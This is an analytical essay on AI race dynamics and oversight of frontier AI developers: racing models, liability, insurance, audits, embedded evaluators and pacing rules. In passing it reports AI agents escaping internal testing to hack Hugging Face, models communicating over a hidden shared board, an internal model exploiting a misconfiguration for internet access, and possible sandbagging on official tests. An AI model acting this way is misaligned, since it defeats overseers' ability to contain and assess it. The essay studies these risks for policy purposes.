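Competition can make developers even less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e measures enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

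Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the cut gains the team ε × s × e/μ. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n, so it costs ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

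s = μ / (e × n),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With more teams, each is less likely to have won anyway and so has less to lose by gambling.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With enmity at its maximum (e = 1) and μ = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
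|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge raises the danger because some teams learn from it that taking a risk is worthwhile. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, so a leader that sees a rival close behind drops nearly all its precautions. However, adding teams can make the race safer if teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. The model is very simple, with one winner and one decision per team, so the table is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size.

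*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed and catastrophe becomes more likely. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

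A firm can rationally join a race even when the prize has negative expected value, as an invented example shows. Suppose AGI is worth 12 units to the firm that builds it first, and a catastrophe is worth −100 to every firm. Two rivals are already racing, with a 10% risk of catastrophe. A third firm that stays out can expect −10. If it joins, the risk rises to 11% and it has a one-in-three chance of winning, so it can expect 0.89 × 12 ÷ 3 − 0.11 × 100, or about −7.4. That is better than −10, so it joins. Yet even a firm certain of winning would expect 0.89 × 12 − 0.11 × 100, or about −0.3, and would be better off if nobody raced.

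In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita says this kind of pressure may explain why some executives ask for regulation while investing billions in AI. A rule that binds every firm lets each one be more careful without falling behind. But limiting access to chips could do harm when there are few firms. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at a critical number of firms. Below that number, extra resources can make AGI safer because some go to safety.

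*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much racing might raise the risk of catastrophe in the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximizes their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance would be 4.1%. That payoff ignores losses to everyone else, so in this model the labs themselves would be better off if something made them all slow down.

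Gan took the assumptions of 18 months and 75% from a pessimistic scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of competition so that the labs would choose that speed. The results are therefore not evidence that the scenario is likely. Still, the model helps separate two reasons that labs rush. Each lab bears only part of the danger it creates, and each wants to win the commercial prize. Averaged over the two orders in which one can remove these causes, competition for the prize accounts for about 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule if the full-speed risk is 75%, and 44% if it is 25%. A policy that only made labs pay for the danger they create would leave much of the pressure to race.

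One lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. Gan also applies the model to the White House accord of September 2026, which has no penalties and no limit on speed, and finds that the accord would not slow the race. Its audits could still reduce risk by making labs put more effort into safety.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can produce a race to the bottom when moving first brings an advantage, but that firms may also hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments. The race is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar.

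### Disagreement about the risk

The traditional remedy for an externality is a Pigouvian tax, which charges whoever causes a harm for the damage to others. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) shows why such taxes may be inadequate for AI.

In one model, a developer sells an algorithm to some or all of N households. Each user gets a benefit u from it, and each additional user imposes an expected harm h on every household and χ × h on the developer. Left alone, the developer releases the algorithm if u is at least χ × h, but society gains only if u is at least (N + χ) × h. With 1,000 households and χ equal to 1, the developer takes into account only 1/1,001 of the total harm.

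A tax equal to the harm that actually occurs would correct this if the developer and society agreed about the risk. It fails if the developer is more optimistic, even if it could pay the tax in full. Suppose a product would earn $3 billion and might cause $500 billion of harm. The government puts the chance at 2%, for an expected harm of $10 billion, and does not want it sold. The developer puts the chance at 0.2%, expects to pay $1 billion, and goes ahead.

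Charging the tax in advance, based on the government's own estimate, solves part of the problem, since a high enough tax will stop a release. But it works poorly for deciding how widely to test a product first. A limited release provides information about harm but also exposes people to it. Optimistic developers expect good results, so they overvalue the test and include too many people. The right tax depends on each developer's optimism, which the government cannot observe and developers could understate to lower their bills. A single rate would be too low for some developers and too high for others.

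Guerreiro and colleagues would instead have the regulator limit the number of people in the test, then approve or refuse a full release based on the results. Every developer in their model wants to test on at least as many people as the limit allows, so the regulator does not need to know what any developer believes. Guerreiro and colleagues compare this with Anthropic's voluntary restricted release of its Mythos model in April 2026.

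The result depends on measuring welfare by the regulator's beliefs and assuming that developers are never more pessimistic than the regulator. If the regulator overestimates the risk, testing and approval will impose that error on everyone. The model also places the danger at release, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped during OpenAI's internal testing, so a check at release would have come too late. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability works well in the opposite conditions, where developers know much more than regulators, the two sides mostly agree about the risk, and courts can enforce what companies owe.

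### Reasons developers might be careful anyway

The $20 billion example includes only financial losses, but a large enough disaster would also kill the company's owners and staff. If there are 5,000 of them, valuing each life at $10 million adds $50 billion to the $1 trillion the company stands to lose, so halving the risk would save it $5.25 billion instead of $5 billion. They would have to value their own lives at about $600 million each to justify the $20 billion measure. A billionaire founder might do so, so fear of death could make a real difference, particularly if the founder controls the company. Many people would also give up a great deal to protect their families or humanity in general.

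Stopping helps less if rivals will build the same technology anyway, because a company that stops removes only its own part of the danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner gains such a large advantage that every player races, no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be.

Other models leave more room for restraint. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed at any time, and the risk of disaster depends on how far their technology has moved ahead of safety. Firms that are level can both pause without a government making them, if they have not gone too far. Gan's summary of the model adds that a high risk rules out perpetual racing, while hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. The finding about hidden capabilities seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowledge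 made races more dangerous, probably because their teams choose once and cannot respond to each other, while these firms can slow down when they see a rival do so. An outside evaluator might confirm that each company is keeping to an agreed pace but not reveal how close the race is, which would provide some of the benefit of openness with less of the danger.

Developers also have a reason to be careful because accidents can damage their reputations. Customers will leave a company whose products hurt them, which is why Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, thinks markets discourage product accidents fairly well. Markets do much less to discourage harm to people who aren't customers. Trout also warns that an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident would damage the whole industry's reputation. If a disaster cost five companies $100 billion each in lost business,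 the company that caused it would have considered only its own $100 billion loss when deciding how careful to be.

Dario Amodei has long hoped that companies would compete to be safe, which he calls a "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic as an attempt to show that a careful developer can succeed commercially. By September 2026 he had concluded that this approach was not enough. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, as badly aligned as those in the Hugging Face incident, could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

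His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to check its safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help to do this because some forms of coordination raise legal difficulties. Third, democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step and asked governments to require it of competitors. The plan is evidence for the fourth premise, since a leading advocate of voluntary competition on safety now thinks companies need common limits.

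Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the commercial race but objects to letting the industry design its own oversight. He thinks Amodei is sincerely concerned but puts commercial ambition first, and that every part of the plan would benefit Anthropic. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He predicts that evaluators paid a fifth as much as their neighbors at Anthropic would eventually apply for jobs there, while evaluators paid the same would depend on the industry's funders. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001.

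Karpf exaggerates when he says that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself, because Amodei wants governments to require outside evaluation. Karpf's point about power is stronger, because a company that can withdraw an evaluator's access can limit what the evaluator learns, and an evaluator without legal authority cannot make the company act on the findings.

### Outside checks and inside knowledge

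Defenders of self-regulation can also argue that developers know their systems best, since they built them and have the records and computers needed to test them. This is a good reason for developers to do much of the safety work, but a weaker reason to let them judge the results alone, because outsiders can learn a great deal when they have access.

METR has had such access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents working inside their companies, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic also gave METR an unredacted version of its report on the model Claude Opus 4.6 for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR thought Anthropic's report generally presented its evidence clearly.

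METR was more critical in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, dated October 20, 2026. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

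The review shows what an outside check can add. Someone who read only Anthropic's conclusion would learn that the risk was low, but not that it might rise as models became more capable. The review is also evidence against the suspicion that an evaluator with close ties to a company will always approve its work. But METR could only publish its opinion, and had no power to make Anthropic improve the monitoring or delay a model.

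Outside evaluators also depend on employees who can speak to them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, citing a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he had heard that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

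The public evidence is not enough to tell which account is right. A company has good reasons to control information that could help a thief or a rival, and an employee who raises a reasonable concern can still break a fair rule in doing so. But under either account, the dispute shows a weakness in voluntary oversight, because OpenAI wrote the rules about what its staff could disclose, investigated the alleged breach and decided the punishment. A law could specify in advance what employees may tell an evaluator and have someone outside the company judge disputes.

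### Liability, insurance and regulation

If developers' incentives are too weak, the simplest way for governments to strengthen them is liability, which needs no new agency and lets each company find the cheapest precautions. It works best for harms that a company could pay for and that a court could trace to a particular model. For larger harms, liability deters a company only up to the value of its assets. Shavell discusses extending liability to parties that control the company and have their own assets, such as a parent corporation, and using the threat of prison to deter people who have too little money for liability to deter them.

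Governments could also require insurance. Since insurers pay for accidents, they have reason to charge careless companies more, inspect them and refuse to cover the worst. Suppose the company in the example had to carry $3 trillion of coverage. A fair premium would be $30 billion, and halving the risk would cut it by $15 billion. The company would also save $5 billion on its own expected loss, for a total of $20 billion, exactly what the safety measure costs. With less coverage, the company would save less than the measure costs, and no single insurer has $3 trillion.

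The calculation also assumes that the insurer can see how careful the company is. If it cannot, the premium does not depend on the company's care, and Shavell shows that compulsory full coverage would then remove any incentive to take care. An uninsured company would at least risk losing its own assets.

Trout, who works at an insurer of AI risks, accepts that poorly designed insurance could make matters worse. He proposes requiring developers to insure against catastrophes but not routine accidents, preferably through a single specialized mutual, which is an insurer its customers own. The mutual could pay for safety research that no developer would fund alone because rivals would also benefit. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer it owns, because the risk would then stay inside the company.

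In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes a voluntary system in which the government would authorize several private bodies to certify developers that meet a higher standard of care. In return for accepting these outside checks, certified developers would get protection from lawsuits over harm their customers cause by misusing a model. Ball thinks competing bodies could adapt faster than a central regulator and try different methods. He includes safeguards to stop them from competing by lowering their standards.

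The weakness of an opt-in system is that its reward is worth no more to a developer than the liability it expects to face. The company in the example expects to lose $10 billion through liability, so it would not adopt the $20 billion measure to get certified, even in return for complete protection. Ball's protection would be worth less than $10 billion to it, because it covers misuse by customers but not accidents in which a developer loses control of its own model. His system could still spread precautions that cost less than the protection is worth.

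Direct regulation can require the $20 billion measure regardless of the company's assets or its managers' beliefs about the risk. It can also bind all domestic competitors at once, so none falls behind the others by complying. Shavell notes that its value depends on whether the regulator knows what to require, and that companies that obey the rules do not pay for the harm that remains. In the example, the measure still leaves a 0.5% risk of $100 trillion in harm, an expected harm of $500 billion. A company could comply fully and still build a system with benefits of only $100 billion. Preventing that would require a charge for the remaining risk or a power to refuse permission.

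| Remedy | What it makes a developer take into account | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Harm up to the value of its assets | Larger harms, and risks the developer underestimates |
| Compulsory insurance | Harm up to its assets plus its coverage | Larger harms, and carelessness the insurer cannot see |
| Opt-in private oversight | Precautions that cost less than the legal protection is worth | Companies that stay out, and expensive precautions |
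| Direct regulation | Whatever precautions the rules require | Dangers the regulator does not recognize, and the cost of the remaining risk |

Because each remedy is imperfect, Shavell suggests that combining them would probably work best. Insurers and private evaluators could supply expertise that a regulator lacks, and the regulator could make their checks compulsory. Liability would still deter the smaller accidents that companies can pay for.

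Some critics want courts to act before a catastrophe occurs. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026).

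Such an order would avoid the main weakness of damages, because it would apply before the harm and would not depend on what the companies could pay. It would also stop all five companies from racing each other, but it would not stop their competitors elsewhere. The leaders' warnings show only that they consider the danger serious. A judge would still have to decide whether stopping development was better than requiring particular precautions, and a court hearing one lawsuit is less able than a specialist regulator to test models and revise its rules as the models change.

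## How much risk oversight would have to remove

The argument's fifth premise is that outside oversight would lower the probability of catastrophe by enough to justify its costs. Nobody has measured how much any form of AI oversight lowers that probability, but an analyst can calculate the reduction at which the benefits would equal the costs, then judge whether oversight could plausibly achieve it. Officials use this method, called break-even analysis, for counterterrorism rules because they can estimate the cost of such a rule far better than the number of attacks it prevents.

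Suppose an oversight system costs $100 billion over ten years, counting every kind of cost. If the harm is the death of all 340 million Americans, valued at $10 million each, the break-even risk reduction is $100 billion ÷ $3.4 quadrillion, or about 1 in 34,000. If the harm is a single cyber disaster costing $300 billion, the break-even reduction is $100 billion ÷ $300 billion, or about 33 percentage points. If the chance of that disaster was below a third without oversight, the system would cost more than the expected harm it prevented, even if it eliminated the risk.

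| Harm | Value | Break-even risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber disaster | $300 billion | 33 percentage points |
| 100,000 American deaths | $1 trillion | 10 percentage points |
| A million American deaths | $10 trillion | 1 percentage point |
| A tenth of Americans die | $340 trillion | 1 in 3,400 |
| All Americans die | $3.4 quadrillion | 1 in 34,000 |

The larger the risk, the smaller the share of it that oversight would have to remove to reach the break-even figure of 1 in 34,000. The superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk from AI comes to about 0.05% per decade, so oversight would have to remove about 6% of that risk. At Chevalier's price of $750,000 per life, the break-even figure rises to about 1 in 2,550, and oversight would have to remove roughly four-fifths of the superforecasters' risk, which is a very demanding standard. The AI experts' estimate is about eight times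 as high, so removing a tenth of that risk would be enough even at Chevalier's price.

One oversight system can guard against several dangers at once, and the benefits add up, but guarding against the less harmful ones adds little. If oversight also cut the chance of the cyber disaster from 20% to 10%, that would be worth $30 billion. The other $70 billion would still have to come from reducing other risks, and the break-even reduction in extinction risk would fall only from 1 in 34,000 to 1 in 49,000. The argument therefore depends heavily on the worst outcomes. Someone who thinks AI will never do worse than a large cyberattack should want only cheap rules. For example, a disclosure law costing $1 billion over the decade would pay for itself if it cut the chance of the $300 billion disaster by a third of a percentage point.

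A very low break-even figure is also a problem for supporters of oversight, because nobody could detect a change of 1 in 34,000 in the chance of extinction. An oversight system that raised the chance by that much would do $100 billion of expected harm on top of its cost. At these stakes, whether oversight reduces risk at all matters more than how much it reduces it.

### Disclosure, audits and embedded evaluators

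On November 30, 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a federal law built on five principles. The law would require companies to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators. It would also limit how fast companies can use AI to improve AI and provide a way to control the pace of frontier development as a whole. Amodei thinks the chance of disaster depends on how developers train, inspect and restrain their models, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll, and that the right choices can make it very small.

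Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that careless developers can make the danger much worse and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he objects that Amodei asserts without argument that care will be enough for much stronger ones, and he considers even Anthropic's own standard "woefully inadequate". If careful work is enough to make AI safe, checking that companies work carefully could remove most of the risk. But if nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligent system safe, inspectors can help mainly by getting companies to wait.

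Disclosure works indirectly. A company has to examine its model to write a report, and someone outside then has to read the report and respond, perhaps by refusing to buy the product, fixing the same flaw elsewhere or passing a stricter law. Amodei's principle would require a risk assessment each time a company began training a new frontier model or using one internally, along with public reports of serious incidents.

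The evidence that publicity changes companies' behavior is mostly anecdotal. Amodei describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. After a few did, he writes, the other companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the approach but notes that applicants may praise a practice mainly to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would give its rivals a false idea of what matters to recruits. Amodei is also describing his own company's influence, so his account is weak evidence about what a law would do.

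Disclosure fails if the company doesn't know what is wrong. *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's models had access to what was in effect a shared message board during months of training, and the company detected this only after its models had hacked Hugging Face. An honest risk report written before the hack would not have mentioned that access. Disclosure can also help attackers, as Lorica (2026) points out in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, so some incident reports may have to go to officials and other developers but not to the public.

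Audits and outside tests can catch dangers that a company misses. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a developer will release a model that causes a catastrophe. If auditors would recognize the danger in a fifth of such cases, and somebody would act on the warning in half of those, the audit lowers the risk by 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1 percentage points. That is 34 times the reduction needed to break even if the catastrophe would kill all Americans. So even rather poor auditors could be worth $100 billion, provided they did not also make people careless.

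Auditors can find weaknesses that a developer's own report plays down, as METR did at Anthropic. They are probably better at checking security than at judging a model's intentions, because they can test whether a training system is connected to the internet. Lorica reports that in September 2026 an internal OpenAI model exploited a network misconfiguration to get limited internet access, and that OpenAI paused some training to strengthen its safeguards. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. An inspector checking ordinary security requirements would have had plenty to look for.

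Lorica describes himself as cautious about new regulation and puts a low probability on catastrophe, but he still supports independent testing. He worries that government agencies will struggle to hire enough people who understand these systems, and that private testers could repeat the failure of the credit rating agencies, which gave top grades to shaky mortgage securities before the financial crisis while collecting fees from the banks that issued them. He would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, an organization with independent standards and a long history of testing how products fail.

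Testers can also miss a danger because someone has hidden it. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) considers the possibility that companies will train their models to do badly on official tests. It suggests that auditors could detect this by training a model further on the tested task to see whether its score jumps, and by using AI to search the company's research records for evidence of it. Both checks require much more access than an auditor gets from a finished product.

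Embedded evaluators, whom Amodei had already proposed in September, would have that access. Anthropic has since embedded METR, SecureBio and Accenture, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). An evaluator inside the company can see a model months before release and notice when staff skip a procedure. This matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during an internal test.

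The main evidence for embedding evaluators is METR's criticism of Anthropic's monitoring, which comes from one evaluator at one company that volunteered. A less willing company could overwhelm evaluators with documents or steer them away from important projects, and evaluators who spend years working alongside its staff may come to share its outlook. Amodei's principle would at least stop a company from ending the arrangement when it disliked the findings. Embedded evaluators could also enforce other rules. The AI Futures Project would have them check how a company divides its computing power, and thinks that interviews with whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties for lying were severe.

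### The power to block a model

An inspection finding lowers risk only if someone acts on it, and a company within months of a rival has strong reasons to go ahead anyway. In June, Amodei asked for a government power to block releases, and he now wants it to cover training and internal use as well. Such a power could reduce risk even if officials never used it, because a developer that expects an inspection with consequences has reason to fix problems beforehand.

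No American agency has used such a power on a frontier model, so the best evidence comes from companies that held models back voluntarily. Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, programs that detect and stop harmful requests, were not good enough for more capable models. Johnson quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic also delayed full internal use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. These decisions show that developers sometimes find their safeguards inadequate shortly before a launch and that waiting is feasible, but not how often officials would decide correctly about a company that disagreed with them.

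Testing may not be reliable enough to show whether an AI company meets a risk limit. The Federal Aviation Administration requires the chance of a catastrophic failure to be below one in a billion per flight-hour, and engineers have the data to check. The AI Futures Project's example of a risk limit for AI is an average of about 1% per month for each of three companies. Whether a company is above or below 1% would be a matter of opinion. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project accepts in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that contested judgments are unavoidable given the current science. He still supports external oversight because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh their own profits against everyone else's safety.

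### Pacing

The case for pacing is that safety research takes time. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* describes the aim as having enough time at each stage to make that stage's systems safe. A slower pace lowers risk only if the rule slows dangerous capabilities, people use the extra months to make AI safer, and less careful developers don't overtake the ones who slow down.

Amodei's fourth principle concerns recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. He would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait. Lifland estimates that such a rule, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months.

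Under the fifth principle, the government could either limit the computing power companies spend on AI research or block the training and use of more capable models until safety measures catch up. Amodei prefers the second because it rewards companies for building safer technology. Johnson reports that Amodei suggested new legislation giving the decision to a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

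Four weeks before Amodei's essay appeared, Lorica questioned what would count as self-improvement under rules restricting it. He asked whether it would include a coding agent improving a company's training software, or running experiments and picking the best result. Without an enforceable definition, he isn't sure what a ban would prohibit. A waiting period partly avoids this problem because it restricts a model by age, so officials only have to decide whether someone is using the model for capability research. That is still hard to decide in a company where AI writes most of the code. Lorica is also unconvinced by proposals to require three to nine months of public use first, since public use may not reveal what a model would do with access to a company's research tools.

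In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains more broadly that nobody has settled what pacing means or how to carry it out. He expects governments to try it at some point anyway, and fears that without better designs they will choose a bad one in a hurry.

### What safety research could buy

Most of the debate is about buying time. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks how much risk a regulator could remove by changing how a developer uses its computing power, or compute. A developer in the model divides its compute among three uses:

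- capability research, which produces stronger models and gets 50% at full speed
- safety research, which makes models less likely to cause harm and gets 5%
- customers, who get 45%.

At full speed, the developer takes 18 months to go from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. A regulator chooses how to divide compute to minimize the risk of permanently losing human control, within two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, because a longer delay could let a rival overtake the developer.

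The hazard, meaning the chance per month of a catastrophe if none has happened yet, is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × Ḟ] × e^(−S).

F is the level of capability, and Ḟ is how fast it is rising. h(F) is the danger of each month spent at that level, because a model in use has repeated chances to cause harm. k(F) is the danger of each step up in capability, however long the step takes. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and every addition of about 0.69 to S halves the hazard rate λ from then on. Adding up λ over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

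Gan's main results start from a 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed:

| Rule | Share of compute for safety | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% throughout | 75% |
| One constant share | 14.8% throughout | 58% |
| One change of share | 25.8%, then 5% | 52% |
| Up to eleven changes | More than a third at first, falling to 5% | 51% |

Spending on safety works best early because knowledge gained in the first months reduces all later hazard. Early spending also takes less away from customers, since the developer has less compute and weaker models then. The rule that reaches 51% for safety returns to the usual 5% by the time capability is halfway to its endpoint.

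If the probability at full speed is 25% instead, the same approach lowers it to 14%. Cumulative hazard falls by a little under half in both cases, from 1.39 to 0.71 in the earlier case and from 0.29 to 0.15 in this one, but the probability falls by 24 percentage points in the earlier case and 11 in this one. Either reduction is thousands of times the break-even figure for the deaths of all Americans.

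In these results all the extra compute comes from customers, so every capability arrives on its original date and the 12-month limit on delay has no effect. The fall in risk comes entirely from more safety research.

Gan says these are conditional scenarios, not estimates of the real risk. The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project, as in Gan's study of racing labs. In the project's example, strict regulation lowers the risk to 40%. Gan interprets this as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start and sets the productivity of safety research at whatever level would make such a pause that effective. So he largely assumes that safety research works well and then calculates how best to obtain it. Someone who doubts that researchers could learn enough in a year to cut the risk from 75% to 40% has no reason to believe the 51%.

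Gan's model is more informative about where the compute should come from. Taking it from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up but delays the finished technology. If customers could immediately use most of the compute that research no longer needs at the end, the delay loses a lot of value, and the compute should come from customers instead. Slowing research is better if they couldn't, or if research takes more than 64% of compute at full speed, regardless of how much customers could use. According to Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. This suggests slowing research, although that share includes free users and some safety work.

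A real regulator would also have to tell safety research from capability research, which Gan's regulator does easily but which is hard in practice because much research is both. In the versions of the model where safety work also makes AI more capable, a rule fixed in advance can leave the risk almost 6 percentage points higher than a better-informed rule would. In the other versions, the difference is a small fraction of a point. The AI Futures Project proposes setting a minimum share of compute for safety and requiring companies to publish nearly all the code and results from it. A company that used that compute for capability research would then be helping its competitors.

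### Anthropic's six-week delay

In his November essay, Amodei also announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. No incident caused the delay. Anthropic will use the time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

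Lifland estimates from his modeling that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. Research continues while the training run is on hold, so the eventual run can use better methods and the company makes up most of the lost time. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models. Lifland expects this to have a larger effect if Anthropic continues the practice, delaying the automation of AI research by about 2 weeks and of white-collar work by about 4 weeks.

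In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) is scathing about the 14 days, comparing Anthropic to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog, somewhere near the Grand Canyon, who offers to slow to 85.

A delay of 2 to 3 days is tiny, but the figure measures only when dangerous capabilities arrive, not how much safer the model will be. Constantin reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to alignment, security and safeguards in recent months and is now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capability researchers. In Gan's model, which concerns compute and not staff, a shift from capability research to safety research adds to safety knowledge and slows capabilities, which gives that knowledge more time to build up. The transfers will quite possibly reduce risk more than the postponement,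 though nobody outside Anthropic can yet tell by how much.

### Weak rules and rules for the wrong firm

Oversight could also increase the risk, for example by letting a developer leave safety to somebody else. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a general-purpose developer that builds an AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a use such as medicine. The developer first makes the system somewhat safe, the specialist can then make it safer, and the two share the revenue. In the simplest version, revenue rises in proportion to the product's final safety, while each firm's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds.

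Suppose the firms split the revenue equally, each gets 1 unit of money for every unit of final safety, and adding an amount x of safety costs x². With no regulation, each firm adds 0.5, because any more would cost it more than it earns. The product ends up with a safety level of 1, and each firm receives 1, spends 0.25, and makes a profit of 0.75.

Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.9, a level it already exceeds. The developer can now add nothing, because the law will make the specialist bring the product up to 0.9 alone. The developer earns 0.9 at no cost, which is better than 0.75. The specialist earns 0.9 and spends 0.81, which leaves only 0.09 but keeps it in business. The rule has lowered safety from 1 to 0.9 and left the specialist much worse off, while the developer gains a little.

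Rules for both firms can instead make the product safer and leave both firms better off than they were without regulation. If the developer must reach 0.6 and the final product 1.2, each firm adds 0.6, spends 0.36 and makes 0.84. Each had been adding too little because half the revenue from its effort went to the other, and the rules commit both to doing more. Laufer and colleagues find that the backfiring occurs in a wide range of settings, as long as the developer would have invested something in safety without the rule and the specialist would have made a profit.

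The model is mainly an argument against regulating only the uses of AI, as in Lorica's preferred approach of applying existing laws to AI applications in each industry. The model is a much weaker objection to Amodei's principles or the FRONTIER Act, which apply directly to the frontier developer. It also assumes that customers pay for safety, so it describes a faulty medical product better than a catastrophe that mostly harms people who never bought the product.

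A weak federal law could still do harm by replacing stronger state laws. Amodei argues that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees. He would let federal law override state law on ordinary matters such as content labels, but would keep any override on frontier safety as narrow as possible.

### False assurance

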